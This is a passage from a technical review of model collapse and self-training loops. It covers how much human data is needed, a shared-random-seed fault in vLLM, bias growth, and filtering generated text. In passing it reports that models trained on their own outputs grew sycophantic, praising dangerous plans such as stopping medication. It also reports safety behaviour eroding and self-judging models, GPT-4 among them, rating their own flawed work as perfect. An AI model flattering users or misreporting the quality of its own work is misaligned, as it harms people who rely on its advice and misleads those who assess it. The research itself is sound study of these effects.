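This is 1.3c for a share of a half, 5.3c for a tenth and 50c for a hundredth. A small share keeps the error from growing without limit, but the error can settle at a high level.

Even one outside data point per round can prevent total collapse in a simple model, as in the earlier calculation for genetic drift. But most rare answers can still disappear, and one outside response in a thousand does almost nothing to offset the loss of variety from low-temperature sampling.

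In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) try to calculate what ratio of human to generated text is enough to prevent collapse when a dataset accumulates. An earlier analysis measured collapse by the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, which can be tiny even when two distributions don't overlap. If one distribution is spread evenly over half of 10,000 possible responses and another over the other half, the distance is only 0.02. The new analysis uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which is at its maximum in this example, and requires more human text than the earlier one.

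With perfect fitting, their condition for stability requires more than about

2 / (T × δ × θ)

human responses for each generated one. Here T is the temperature, δ is the probability of the rarest human response, and θ is the lowest probability of any response in the distribution where the loop settles. For the 60 to 40 split at temperature 0.7, this is about 18 to 1. If the rarest response has a probability of 1%, it is 20,000 to 1 even at temperature 1.

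These ratios are enough for the proof, but a loop may need far less human text. At temperature 1 with perfect fitting, the model in the paper's equation moves towards the human distribution with any positive amount of human text. At temperature 0.7, a ratio of 1 to 1 keeps the 60 to 40 split from going beyond 66 to 34. A developer therefore shouldn't use the theorem to decide how much human text to buy.

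### The dispute over realism

Schaeffer and colleagues argue in their 2025 review of definitions that many predictions of collapse rest on conditions developers don't face, and that several of the worst outcomes are easy to avoid. Training sets for large models have usually grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Developers have little reason to discard all earlier human text after each model, and most also filter generated text before using it.

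This is a strong argument against applying the replacement experiments to pretraining, but a weaker one against applying them to post-training. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its latest responses, without keeping earlier targets, is running a replacement loop. Even a growing corpus may contain little human text about some subjects. If most writing about a recent event comes from models, keeping old web pages doesn't help, because they predate the event. The human share therefore matters for each subject as well as for the whole corpus.

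### Restarting from the base model or continuing

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities halfway from their starting point to those of the training text. If every round restarts from the base model, the new probabilities are always an equal mix of the base model's and the generated text's. This preserves variety as a 50% share of human data would. If every round instead continues from the latest model, the base model is no longer mixed back in, and sampling at a low temperature eventually leaves only the most common answer.

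*Break Step* made the only direct comparison between restarting from the base model each round and continuing from the previous round's model. It trained StableLM-2-1.6B both ways on the model's own continuations of Wikipedia text. After three rounds, the two versions' continuations had the same perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2-large, and nearly the same variety. But this was a single pair of runs at temperature 1, where there is little sharpening for a restart to counteract. Restarting should help more at low temperatures, although nobody has tested this.

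Restarting from a fresh copy of the base model doesn't remove faults already in the training set, so the new model can learn them again.

### One random seed for every prompt

Text-generation software can cause collapse much faster than any of these models of a loop predict. *Break Step* studied eight base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings from Wikipedia at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, with mild repetition penalties. A filter kept 2,100 continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them once. The main measure was distinct-4, the number of different four-word sequences as a share of all four-word sequences, in 800 of the continuations.

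The researchers generated the text with vLLM, a widely used program. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number q from an exponential distribution for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest p/q, where p is the token's probability. With this method, each token is chosen with probability p. But if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same random numbers at each position. A token with a very small q is then chosen at the same position in many unrelated texts.

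If a token with probability p has the random number q, it wins in about this share of the texts:

exp[−q(1 − p)/p]

Suppose p is 5% and q is at its 5th percentile, about 0.051. The token then appears at that position in 38% of the texts instead of 5%. If the next model learned that rate exactly and the software reused the same numbers, the token would appear in 92% of texts in the second round and over 99% in the third.

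The researchers separated the effect of sharing a seed across prompts from the effect of reusing it across rounds. These are the distinct-4 scores for two models after three rounds, from starting values of 0.98 or higher:

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all prompts, the same every round | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One for all prompts, new every round | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| One per prompt, the same every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
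| One per prompt, new every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast collapse required both sharing and reusing seeds. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 continuations before training, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. Seven of the eight models collapsed this way, scoring between 0.05 and 0.38 after three rounds. When every prompt had its own seed, the same seven models scored at least 0.98 after three rounds.

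Changing the shared seed each round only slowed the problem. After eight rounds, one phrase appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's continuations, and another appeared in 30% of those from a third model, Minitron-4B. Generating text with separate seeds didn't fully repair a model that had already collapsed. StableLM-2-1.6B's score recovered to 0.82, but its dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of continuations.

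The fault can also spread from one part of a dataset to the rest. In one run, StableLM-3B used the shared seed for only 30% of prompts. After five rounds, the score was 0.20 for continuations of those prompts and had fallen to 0.83 for the others.

At temperature 0.7, reusing the same seed made little difference over six rounds. Variety still declined slowly with separate seeds, from 0.99 to 0.92 in StableLM-2-1.6B. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor remedy, because it also reduces variety.

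Even with separate seeds, Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B became incoherent within three rounds, although their distinct-4 scores after the third round were 0.98 or higher. Granite first produced disconnected words, then loops of brackets and punctuation. By the third round, 93% of its continuations contained a long run of symbols. Perplexity alone would also have been misleading, because Granite's rose from 104 to 669 in the second round and then fell to 319 as runs of symbols became more common.

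### What the seed result means for earlier experiments

*Break Step* found signs of the same fault in a published study by Kazdan and colleagues, which used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The study's script sent 64 identical empty prompts under one seed and asked for 64 responses to each. When the *Break Step* researchers ran the same call with a smaller model, the 4,096 responses contained only 64 different texts. In the study's released data for the second round of one run, 12,531 responses contained 907 different texts. The *Break Step* researchers don't know how much this duplication affected the study's conclusions.

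The repeated seed is unlikely to explain the original collapse result, because Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which makes no random draws. Their experiment has other limitations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated their stories with vLLM, so their datasets are worth checking for repeated openings. A shared seed could have made replacement look worse at temperature 1, but it probably wouldn't explain the much larger damage at temperature 0.3, since reusing a seed had little effect even at 0.7.

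*Break Step* mostly relies on one run per condition, with small models and one training method. The difference between shared and separate seeds is large enough to be convincing, and it recurred with a second seed in three models. The incoherence in Granite and the Qwen models may depend on the training method or the prompts.

### A checklist for a training loop

1. **Define failure before starting.** Set limits for loss on unseen human text, variety within each prompt, and accuracy on the tasks that matter.
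2. **Keep the original human text in every round.** Set a minimum share for each important topic and language, and add new human text as the generated part grows.
3. **Run controls.** Train one model for longer on the original text alone. Also run a loop on human text only, as *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) did alongside loops with 0% and 10% human text. That study used new text in every round, which prevents repetition from confusing the comparison.
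4. **Sample at temperature 1 without truncation where quality allows.** If the text needs a lower temperature, keep the human share high and expect some loss of variety.
5. **Give every request its own seed, and check the output before training.** In five of the models in *Break Step*, 6% to 9% of continuations shared their first three words with another continuation under a shared seed. With separate seeds, at most 0.3% did.
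6. **Make one pass over each generated response.** If the model needs more training, generate new responses or repeat the human text.
7. **Restart from the base model unless the loop has to build on skills from earlier rounds.** Save every round's model and training set, so that it is possible to go back.
8. **Measure quality and variety together.** Read a random sample from every round, because symbols and disconnected words can score as highly varied.
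9. **Repeat the loop with different seeds before scaling it up.** Use the same number of rounds as the real project, since a slow bias may not show in the first three or four.

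## Testing whether biases and traits grow from round to round

Models trained on their own text can become more partisan or more flattering from round to round while the usual measures of quality, such as loss and variety, stay steady. Developers therefore have to measure these traits directly. Two theories predict when small changes in a trait add up, and experiments have found that traits can either grow or fade.

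### Consistent calibration

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use photographs of female health workers to show how a bias can grow. Nothing in the pictures shows whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, and people have labelled two thirds of the pictures "nurse". A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If users post these labels online and the developer collects them for the next training set, the share of pictures labelled "nurse" rises above two thirds, even though each label was the best available guess. A classifier that draws each label at random from its predicted probabilities will label two thirds of the new pictures "nurse", so the share stays the same.

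A training method is consistently calibrated if its models' outputs show about the same bias as their training data. Bias here means the average of any chosen statistic, such as the share of nurse labels or toxic responses. The method has a calibration error of δ if, in expectation, the model's average differs from the training data's by at most δ, no matter how people or models labelled the same set of inputs.

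Suppose every round adds m new human samples and k samples from the latest model to all the earlier data. Let D be the distance between the training data's average and the human average. The model adds an error of at most δ, so its outputs are off by at most D + δ, and the whole new batch is off by at most

k/(m + k) × (D + δ)

The training data stops moving when this equals D, which gives D = kδ/m. The model's own bias is then at most

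D + δ = (m + k)/m × δ

The limit on the total shift is δ, the shift in a single round, divided by the human share of the new data. If half the new samples are human, the limit is 2δ. If one in ten is human, it is 10δ, so a method that shifts the share of toxic responses by one percentage point in a single round can shift it by at most ten points over any number of rounds. Without new human data there is no limit, which agrees with the earlier result that a constant shift keeps adding up under accumulation.

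The theorem assumes that the inputs always come from the same distribution and that the calibration error doesn't increase as the dataset grows. Its limit applies to the average over many possible loops, so a single loop can exceed it by chance.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. In one set of pictures, half showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of dog predictions had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. A second task had a much larger calibration error. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. Predictions for activities with mostly men shifted towards men, so an average over all activities could have hidden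 both changes.

For text, they had GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new completions. The sampling method made a large difference:

| Measure | Top-p 0.9, first round | Top-p 0.9, last round | Beam search, first round | Beam search, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic completions | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

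Beam search behaves like the classifier that always picks the most likely label. Under beam search, the use of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text in this experiment, grew by more than the theoretical limit. It could exceed the limit because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, while the true δ covers every dataset the loop might produce.

A stable loop can still be badly calibrated, as it was for toxicity. In the human data, 23% of completions were toxic, and the models that used top-p stayed 8.5 points off that rate from the first round to the last.

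### Iterated learning

The second theory comes from research on how languages evolve. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who follow Bayes' rule:

P(language | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | language) × P(language)

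The last factor, the prior, is how plausible the learner finds each language before hearing anything. If all learners share a prior and each draws a language at random according to the probabilities on the left, the chain converges to the prior, whatever language it started with.

In an invented example, speakers of one dialect say "sofa" 80% of the time and "couch" 20%, and speakers of another do the reverse. Every learner starts with a 70% prior for the sofa dialect and hears one sentence. If the first speaker uses the couch dialect, the next learner adopts the sofa dialect with probability 48%, the one after that with probability 63%, and the probability approaches 70% in later rounds. If each learner hears ten sentences instead, the drift is slower. The probability takes about 41 rounds to reach 63%, but it still approaches 70%.

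The result depends on how learners choose. If each learner hears one sentence and then always adopts the more probable dialect, a prior of 85% for the sofa dialect is enough to make every learner adopt it, whatever they hear. As in the nurse problem, a preference becomes a certainty because learners always choose the likeliest option.

A growing supply of data can also prevent convergence. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that slightly and steadily lengthening the training sessions is enough to stop a chain from forgetting its starting language.

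Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the theory to language models that learn from their own output. They proved that repeated self-training amplifies the biases in the prior if the models' learning approximates Bayes' rule. A real model has no explicit prior. The nearest equivalent is everything that makes some text easier for it to learn or produce, including its pretraining. This is the same in every round only if each round restarts from the same model.

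The theory predicts that a trait will grow if the prior favours it more strongly than the current training data does, and fade if the prior favours it less. A habit from pretraining should therefore be more likely to grow than an unusual one that a developer has just added with a few examples.

A change may also reverse in later rounds. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten rounds, restarting from the base model each time. They measured how systematically the grammar of the generated sentences followed their meaning. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so stopping at the third round would have shown only growth. They also sampled at temperature 0.8 and trained on each text three times, which sharpens a distribution on its own, so we can't attribute the whole change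 to the models' prior.

### Political leaning in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then generated 64 tokens after each headline and after each 64-token block of the original articles. These continuations formed 1,518 new articles, which replaced the previous training set, and the researchers repeated the process for ten rounds. They measured the political leaning of the generated articles with a classifier trained on other articles from the same period.

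An unbiased model would have produced about 33% right-leaning articles. GPT-2 produced 46.8% before fine-tuning and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The right-leaning share then peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round, while the share of centrist articles stayed near 35%.

The models generated text deterministically, which should make biases grow according to the theory of calibration. The first model already repeated whole sentences, and by the tenth round most of the text was incoherent, although its perplexity had fallen. A classifier trained on human journalism may not label such text meaningfully, so repetition could explain some of the apparent shift.

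Two remedies worked in this experiment. In the tenth round, 41.9% of the articles were right-leaning when each round included a random 10% of the human articles, and 42.7% were when the researchers kept all earlier data. Both figures are closer to balance than the first model's. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that these methods reduce the growth of bias. The published version of *Bias Amplification* (2025) argues instead that bias can grow even when a developer has prevented collapse.

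That change rests partly on a second experiment, which started from 1,518 centrist articles and kept 10% of the human articles in every training set. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten rounds. All the human articles were centrist, so a perfectly calibrated model would have produced 100%. Wang and colleagues count the rise as growing bias, but the gap between the model and its human data shrank from 27 points to 12, which is the effect that keeping human text should have. Developers who keep human text in the training set pull the model towards that text, including any slant it has.

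The paper also reports that different neurons track bias and quality. Across 66 versions of the model, changes in the weights of 3,243 of the 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in bias, and 1,033 with changes in quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, compared with about 364 expected by chance. This is consistent with bias and quality changing independently, but correlations alone can't show that the neurons cause either change.

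### The gender gap in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In each later round, the model generated a new set of the same size, which replaced the previous one as training data.

They generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so nearly half of the average text was human-written. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. They also compared loops that continued from the previous model with loops that restarted each round.

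To measure bias, they showed the model human biographies from a separate test set and had it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. They then combined the 28 differences into one gap by squaring them, averaging, and taking the square root. These are the gaps in percentage points:

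| Round | Seeded, continuing | Few-shot, continuing | Seeded, restarting | Few-shot, restarting | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 | not reported |

Every loop with generated text had a larger gap than the control, which trained repeatedly on human text, at every round they shared. This is the best evidence that generated text widened the gap. In the seeded loop that continued from the previous model, the largest differences grew in the direction of gender stereotypes. After five rounds, accuracy was 49 points higher for male attorneys than for female ones, up from 21, and 43 points higher for female nurses than for male ones, up from 9.

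The pattern over time is less clear. When the seeded loop restarted each round, the gap jumped in the first round and then fluctuated without a steady trend. It averaged 17.1 points over five rounds, almost the same as the 17.4 points in the loop that did not restart. The researchers say restarting partly prevents the problem, but with few-shot generation the restarting loop had the larger gap from the third round onwards.

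They report no repeated runs, and some of the results look noisy. With seeded generation and restarts, the difference for nurses went from 8 points in the third round to 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. A single profession can therefore move the overall gap by several points in one round, so the rise from 13.2 to 20.4 is hard to interpret without repeated runs.

Other measures of bias moved in different directions. In the seeded loop that continued, one score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. It measures how strongly the model's probabilities vary between gendered versions of a sentence. But in a test of sentence pairs, the model preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 55.6% of pairs, down from 57.8%.

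### Whether bias rises before quality falls

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. They point out that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded loop that continued, while the gap widened. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Generated text is usually more predictable than human text, and more so as a model sharpens, so perplexity on it can fall while the model gets worse at predicting human writing. Loss on human biographies kept out of training would have been a fairer test.

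Their other general measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. In the first round of the same loop, the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU accuracy barely changed (42.0% compared with 42.1%), which supports their claim. However, MMLU accuracy had fallen to 35.5% by the third round, before the largest increase in the gap.

Repeated training on a small set of biographies, rather than generated text, apparently caused most of the fall in MMLU accuracy. Accuracy fell to 34.6% after four further rounds on human text alone and to 33.8% after four rounds of seeded generation. The controls therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: generated text widened the gender gap, while repeated training on biographies of any kind reduced general knowledge.

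The gap can shrink as a model gets worse. In the few-shot loop that continued, the gap fell from 18.8 to 13.5 points between the second and fifth rounds, while MMLU accuracy dropped from 39% to 25% and accuracy at identifying professions dropped from 79% to 72%. A model that can no longer tell two professions apart may choose the same one for men and women, which makes the gap look smaller. Developers should report accuracy for each group as well as the difference between groups.

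### Seven implanted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found little growth in a wider set of experiments. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They fine-tuned models on a small set of examples that showed one of seven traits, then trained each next model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits were:

- a mystical, emotional tone, which they call bliss
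- superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement
- cynicism about human nature
- pessimism about shares in the chip company Nvidia
- misalignment, which in these examples meant reckless financial advice

GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in responses to 12 prompts. A run counted as showing growth if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the score of the first model with the trait. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

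The results depended on the training method and on where each round started:

| Training method | Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat responses | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed, with growth in a few settings |
| Next-token training on documents | Initial model | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| Next-token training on documents | Previous model | No clear growth in the one model tested |
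| DPO | Previous model | Growth in many settings, strong for bliss but minimal for misalignment |
| DPO | Initial model | Growth mostly absent |

Under SFT, small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 responses. With 26 examples at the start, the score fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets mostly preserved the trait. With 250 or 1,000 responses per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in other runs the trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing. This is consistent with iterated learning, in which more data slows the drift.

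The researchers also repeated settings where a trait had grown under SFT. When they kept the same first model and changed only the later random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in only 1 of 170. This was partly because implanting a trait was unreliable, so a retrained first model often had little of it to pass on. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 moved the first model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly.

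When a trait grew, the model's writing usually got worse. Models that became more superstitious ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and models that became more hopeless repeated apologies. Sycophancy was more worrying because the text stayed fluent while the model praised dangerous plans, such as stopping medication. Under DPO, the coherence score often stayed high, but sentences became very short.

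The experiments could have missed some growth. The 15-point threshold is high, so a trait could rise two points a round for seven rounds without counting as growth. The twelve prompts cover only a small share of the ways a trait might appear. Most of the training sets were also tiny, and pretraining on billions of documents could have different effects.

### Why DPO behaves differently

In SFT, each new model is trained to imitate the previous one. In the DPO experiments, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so training rewarded whatever distinguished the two, including any trait the latest model showed more often.

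DPO trained to its optimum on these pairs would produce

π_new(y) ∝ π_start(y) × [π_latest(y) / π_initial(y)]^(1/β)

where π_start is the model at the start of the round. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of its responses and the latest model in 18%, and the two models otherwise write alike. The odds of the trait have then doubled. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the starting odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even a round that restarts from the initial model would then raise the trait to 99%.

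Roe and colleagues saw nothing like this when they restarted, probably because each round made only one pass over a few dozen or a few hundred pairs and stopped far from the optimum. Such short steps add up only if each round continues from the last. If every round doubles the odds of a trait, five rounds raise it from 10% to 78% in a continuing loop, but only to 18% in a loop that restarts. Restarting may therefore protect less when each round trains for longer. They saw growth in only one restarting setup, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the score stopped rising after the second round.

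The choice of rejected responses mattered less than this calculation might suggest. The trait still grew when the researchers took them from the model two rounds earlier instead of the initial model. For DPO to strengthen the trait, the chosen responses only have to show it more often than the rejected ones, which could happen in a real product if users tend to prefer agreeable responses.

Repeated training can also weaken a trait that developers want to keep. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that a model's safety behaviour can erode over rounds of self-distillation on harmless data. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause this erosion.

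### What could reconcile the results

The origin of the trait may matter most. The models had learned the political slant and the gender gap from very large amounts of text before the loops began. Roe and colleagues added their traits with a handful of examples and then usually returned to a model without the trait. Iterated learning predicts that biases learned from so much text will grow or persist, and that traits added this way will decay. Nobody has tested this directly by following a pretrained bias and an implanted trait through the same loop.

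The experiments also put different pressures on their models. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, which favours whatever is already most likely. Continual DPO rewards a difference between two models. SFT on sampled responses applies no comparable pressure unless temperature or repeated passes sharpen the distribution, so a trait should mostly persist or drift.

Continuing to train the previous round's model doesn't seem to be enough to make biases and traits grow. Traits did not clearly grow when Roe and colleagues trained one model continuously on its own documents. Under seeded generation, the average gap for the biographies was almost the same with and without restarts. Growth probably needs both a consistent push and a way for its effects to add up.

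The disagreement is partly about what counts as growth. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points between the first fine-tuned model and the peak, and the gender gap rose by 7.2 points. Neither change would reach the 15-point threshold, although the scales are not directly comparable. A single jump followed by a plateau also differs from steady growth. A model can pass on a trait in one round, as in subliminal learning, but the trait grows only if the next model shows it more strongly.

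### Running a test

Before running a whole loop, a developer can test a single round on several training sets in which the trait appears in, say, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the responses. They train a fresh copy of the model on each set, sample it with the planned settings, and measure how often the trait appears in responses to new prompts. If a model trained on a 50% share produces the trait 55% of the time, a loop that starts at 50% and trains a fresh copy of the model each round should drift upwards. It should settle where the output share equals the training share. The largest difference between the two shares is also a better estimate of δ than the first model alone. If new human text makes up a share h of each round's additions, δ/h then gives a rough limit for a loop that accumulates data.

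This shortcut can't predict what happens when each round continues training the previous model, because the result depends on the model's parameters as well as the text. For DPO, the developer can first compare how often the trait appears in the chosen and rejected responses. If it is more common in the chosen responses, continual training will probably strengthen it.

A full test compares several loops that train on the same amount of text for the same number of passes:

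| Loop | Text in each round | Start of each round | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | New human text, or the same human text if there is no more | Previous model | Effect of repeated training alone |
| Restarting | Generated text | Same initial model | Effect that the text passes on |
| Continuing | Generated text | Previous model | Further build-up in the parameters |
| Planned mixture | Generated text and the intended share of human text | As in the real project | Whether the human text limits growth |

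The most important comparison is between the human control and the continuing loop, because they differ only in who wrote the text. Without such a control, Proskurina and colleagues could easily have blamed generated biographies for the whole fall in MMLU accuracy.

Each loop needs several runs, and each run should train its first model again with a different seed. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, then with five runs per loop, the difference between two loops' average scores has a standard error of 1.9 points. A difference of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a two-point difference would take around twenty runs per loop.

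The developer should use hundreds of evaluation prompts from human text that no round uses for training. For a trait that a response either shows or lacks, 500 independent responses give a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Comparing the model's responses with human responses to the same prompts shows whether the model is moving towards or away from people on that trait. That direction was easy to misread in Wang and colleagues' experiment with centrist articles. The developer should also report results for each group and topic, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

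Besides the usual checks on held-out human text and general tasks, the developer should measure in every round how often the model refuses harmful requests, and score the trait again using only the coherent responses. If the trait grows across all responses but not among the coherent ones, the measured growth reflects a loss of quality rather than a change in character.

Ten rounds are a reasonable minimum for testing a loop that will run indefinitely. The analysis should compare the trend over all rounds with the trend in the human control. Picking the highest score from the later rounds makes growth look more likely in longer loops, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance when there are more rounds.

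## Selecting generated text and restoring human variety

When a training loop drifts, developers can filter the generated text to keep errors out of the next training set, and use different prompts or further training to restore the model's variety. These aims often conflict, because a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring responses tends to select ones that are similar to each other.

### How a filter adds information

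Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Training it on all its answers leaves that share unchanged on average, and so does training it on a random half of them. If a checker keeps only the correct answers, the model trains only on correct ones, and the new information comes from the checker's verdict on each answer.

If a filter keeps response y with probability a(y), the distribution of the kept text is

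p(y) a(y) / Z

where Z is the overall share of responses that the filter keeps. When a is the same for every response, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it raises the share of whatever it keeps more often than average, whether or not the developer wanted that. An imperfect checker still helps. If it keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 43%. But no filter can supply an answer that the model never writes.

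A model's own probabilities can be a poor substitute for a checker. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. For each matrix, they had the model produce 50 candidate answers by beam search. These are the shares of matrices, in per cent, for which the chosen answer was close enough to the truth:

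| Allowed error | One answer, most likely token at each step | Most probable of 50 | Most accurate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9 | 65.9 | 90.4 |
| 1% | 20.2 | 19.2 | 60.4 |
| 0.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 22.9 |

The model often produced a good answer without ranking it first. Picking the most accurate candidate requires knowing the true answer, so the last column is an upper limit on what selection could achieve.

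Feng and colleagues also calculate how good a filter has to be in a simplified case with two possible labels and unlimited data. The source model mislabels a share e of the examples, and the filter keeps a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. A classifier trained on the kept examples learns the right rule if correct labels outnumber wrong ones:

(1 − e) φ > e ψ, or e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

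Without a filter, φ and ψ are equal, so training can work when the source model is wrong up to half the time. With the 90% and 30% filter, the source model can be wrong up to three quarters of the time. Beyond that limit, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. A strict filter that discards many correct answers can still work, because only the ratio of ψ to φ matters. On real tasks, the acceptable error rate is lower because data is limited and the wrong answers that pass a filter may share a pattern that the next model learns.

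In experiments with eigenvalues and with news summaries by Llama 2, models trained on unfiltered generated text were worse than the model that generated it, but even imperfect selection could make them better than that model. For the summaries, selection by Llama 2 itself worked better than selection by the stronger Llama 3. A developer should therefore measure φ and ψ on a few hundred hand-checked responses instead of assuming that a more capable judge is a better filter.

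### Exact checks, judges and self-judgement

Filters differ in what their verdicts depend on, and so in how they fail:

| Filter | Basis of the verdict | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker, such as a unit test | A fixed rule | Passes errors the rule doesn't cover, and is rarely available for open-ended text |
| Separate judge | Another model's assessment | May share the source model's blind spots or favour text like its own |
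| Reward model | Predictions of human preference | Rewards length, formatting or familiar wording |
| The model's own judgement | Its own probabilities or ratings | Approves its own mistakes |

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) compared outside checks with self-judgement as ways to filter a code model's training data over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. One outside check tested whether Python could compile the program, and another applied fixed rules on length and repetition. For self-judgement, the model wrote 20,000 programs, and the filter kept either the quarter to which the model assigned the highest probability or the quarter it rated most strongly as good.

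These are the shares of problems that each model solved at the first attempt, in per cent, on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+, two sets of programming problems. The last two columns show whichever filter of each kind finished higher on HumanEval+:

| Model | Start | No filter | Outside check | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
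| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model finished far below its starting point, whatever the filter. Self-judgement beat the outside checks for three of the four models on HumanEval+, but for only two on MBPP+. For StarCoder2 and Code Llama, using no filter gave the best result on MBPP+.

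Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their outside checks were too weak to test this. A program that compiles can still give the wrong answer, and none of the filters ran unit tests. In the Qwen model's fifth round, 90% of the programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 33% without a filter and 32% after self-judgement, but the model's benchmark scores still collapsed. Part of the fall may have come from training repeatedly on the same 5,000 programs, which concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs even when the programs are good.

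The paper explains why self-judgement can stop working. If a model approves everything it is likely to write, a(y) is the same for all its responses, so training proceeds as if there were no filter. In the clearest case, a model's approval scores rose while its benchmark results fell. A filter that keeps only the top-scoring quarter of responses can't approve everything, but it does no better than random selection once the scores no longer track correctness.

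A similar problem appeared without any training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate text, criticise their own translations and revise them ten times, accepting a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. For translations from Yoruba, GPT-4's scores started 8.1 points above a human rater's on a 25-point scale and ended 14.6 points above. The rater, who checked 50 examples, found no measurable improvement in the translations. One source sentence was about four-month-old mice, but GPT-4's translation referred to four rats. After two revisions, GPT-4 rated the translation perfect, although it still referred to four rats.

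### Three filters over ten rounds

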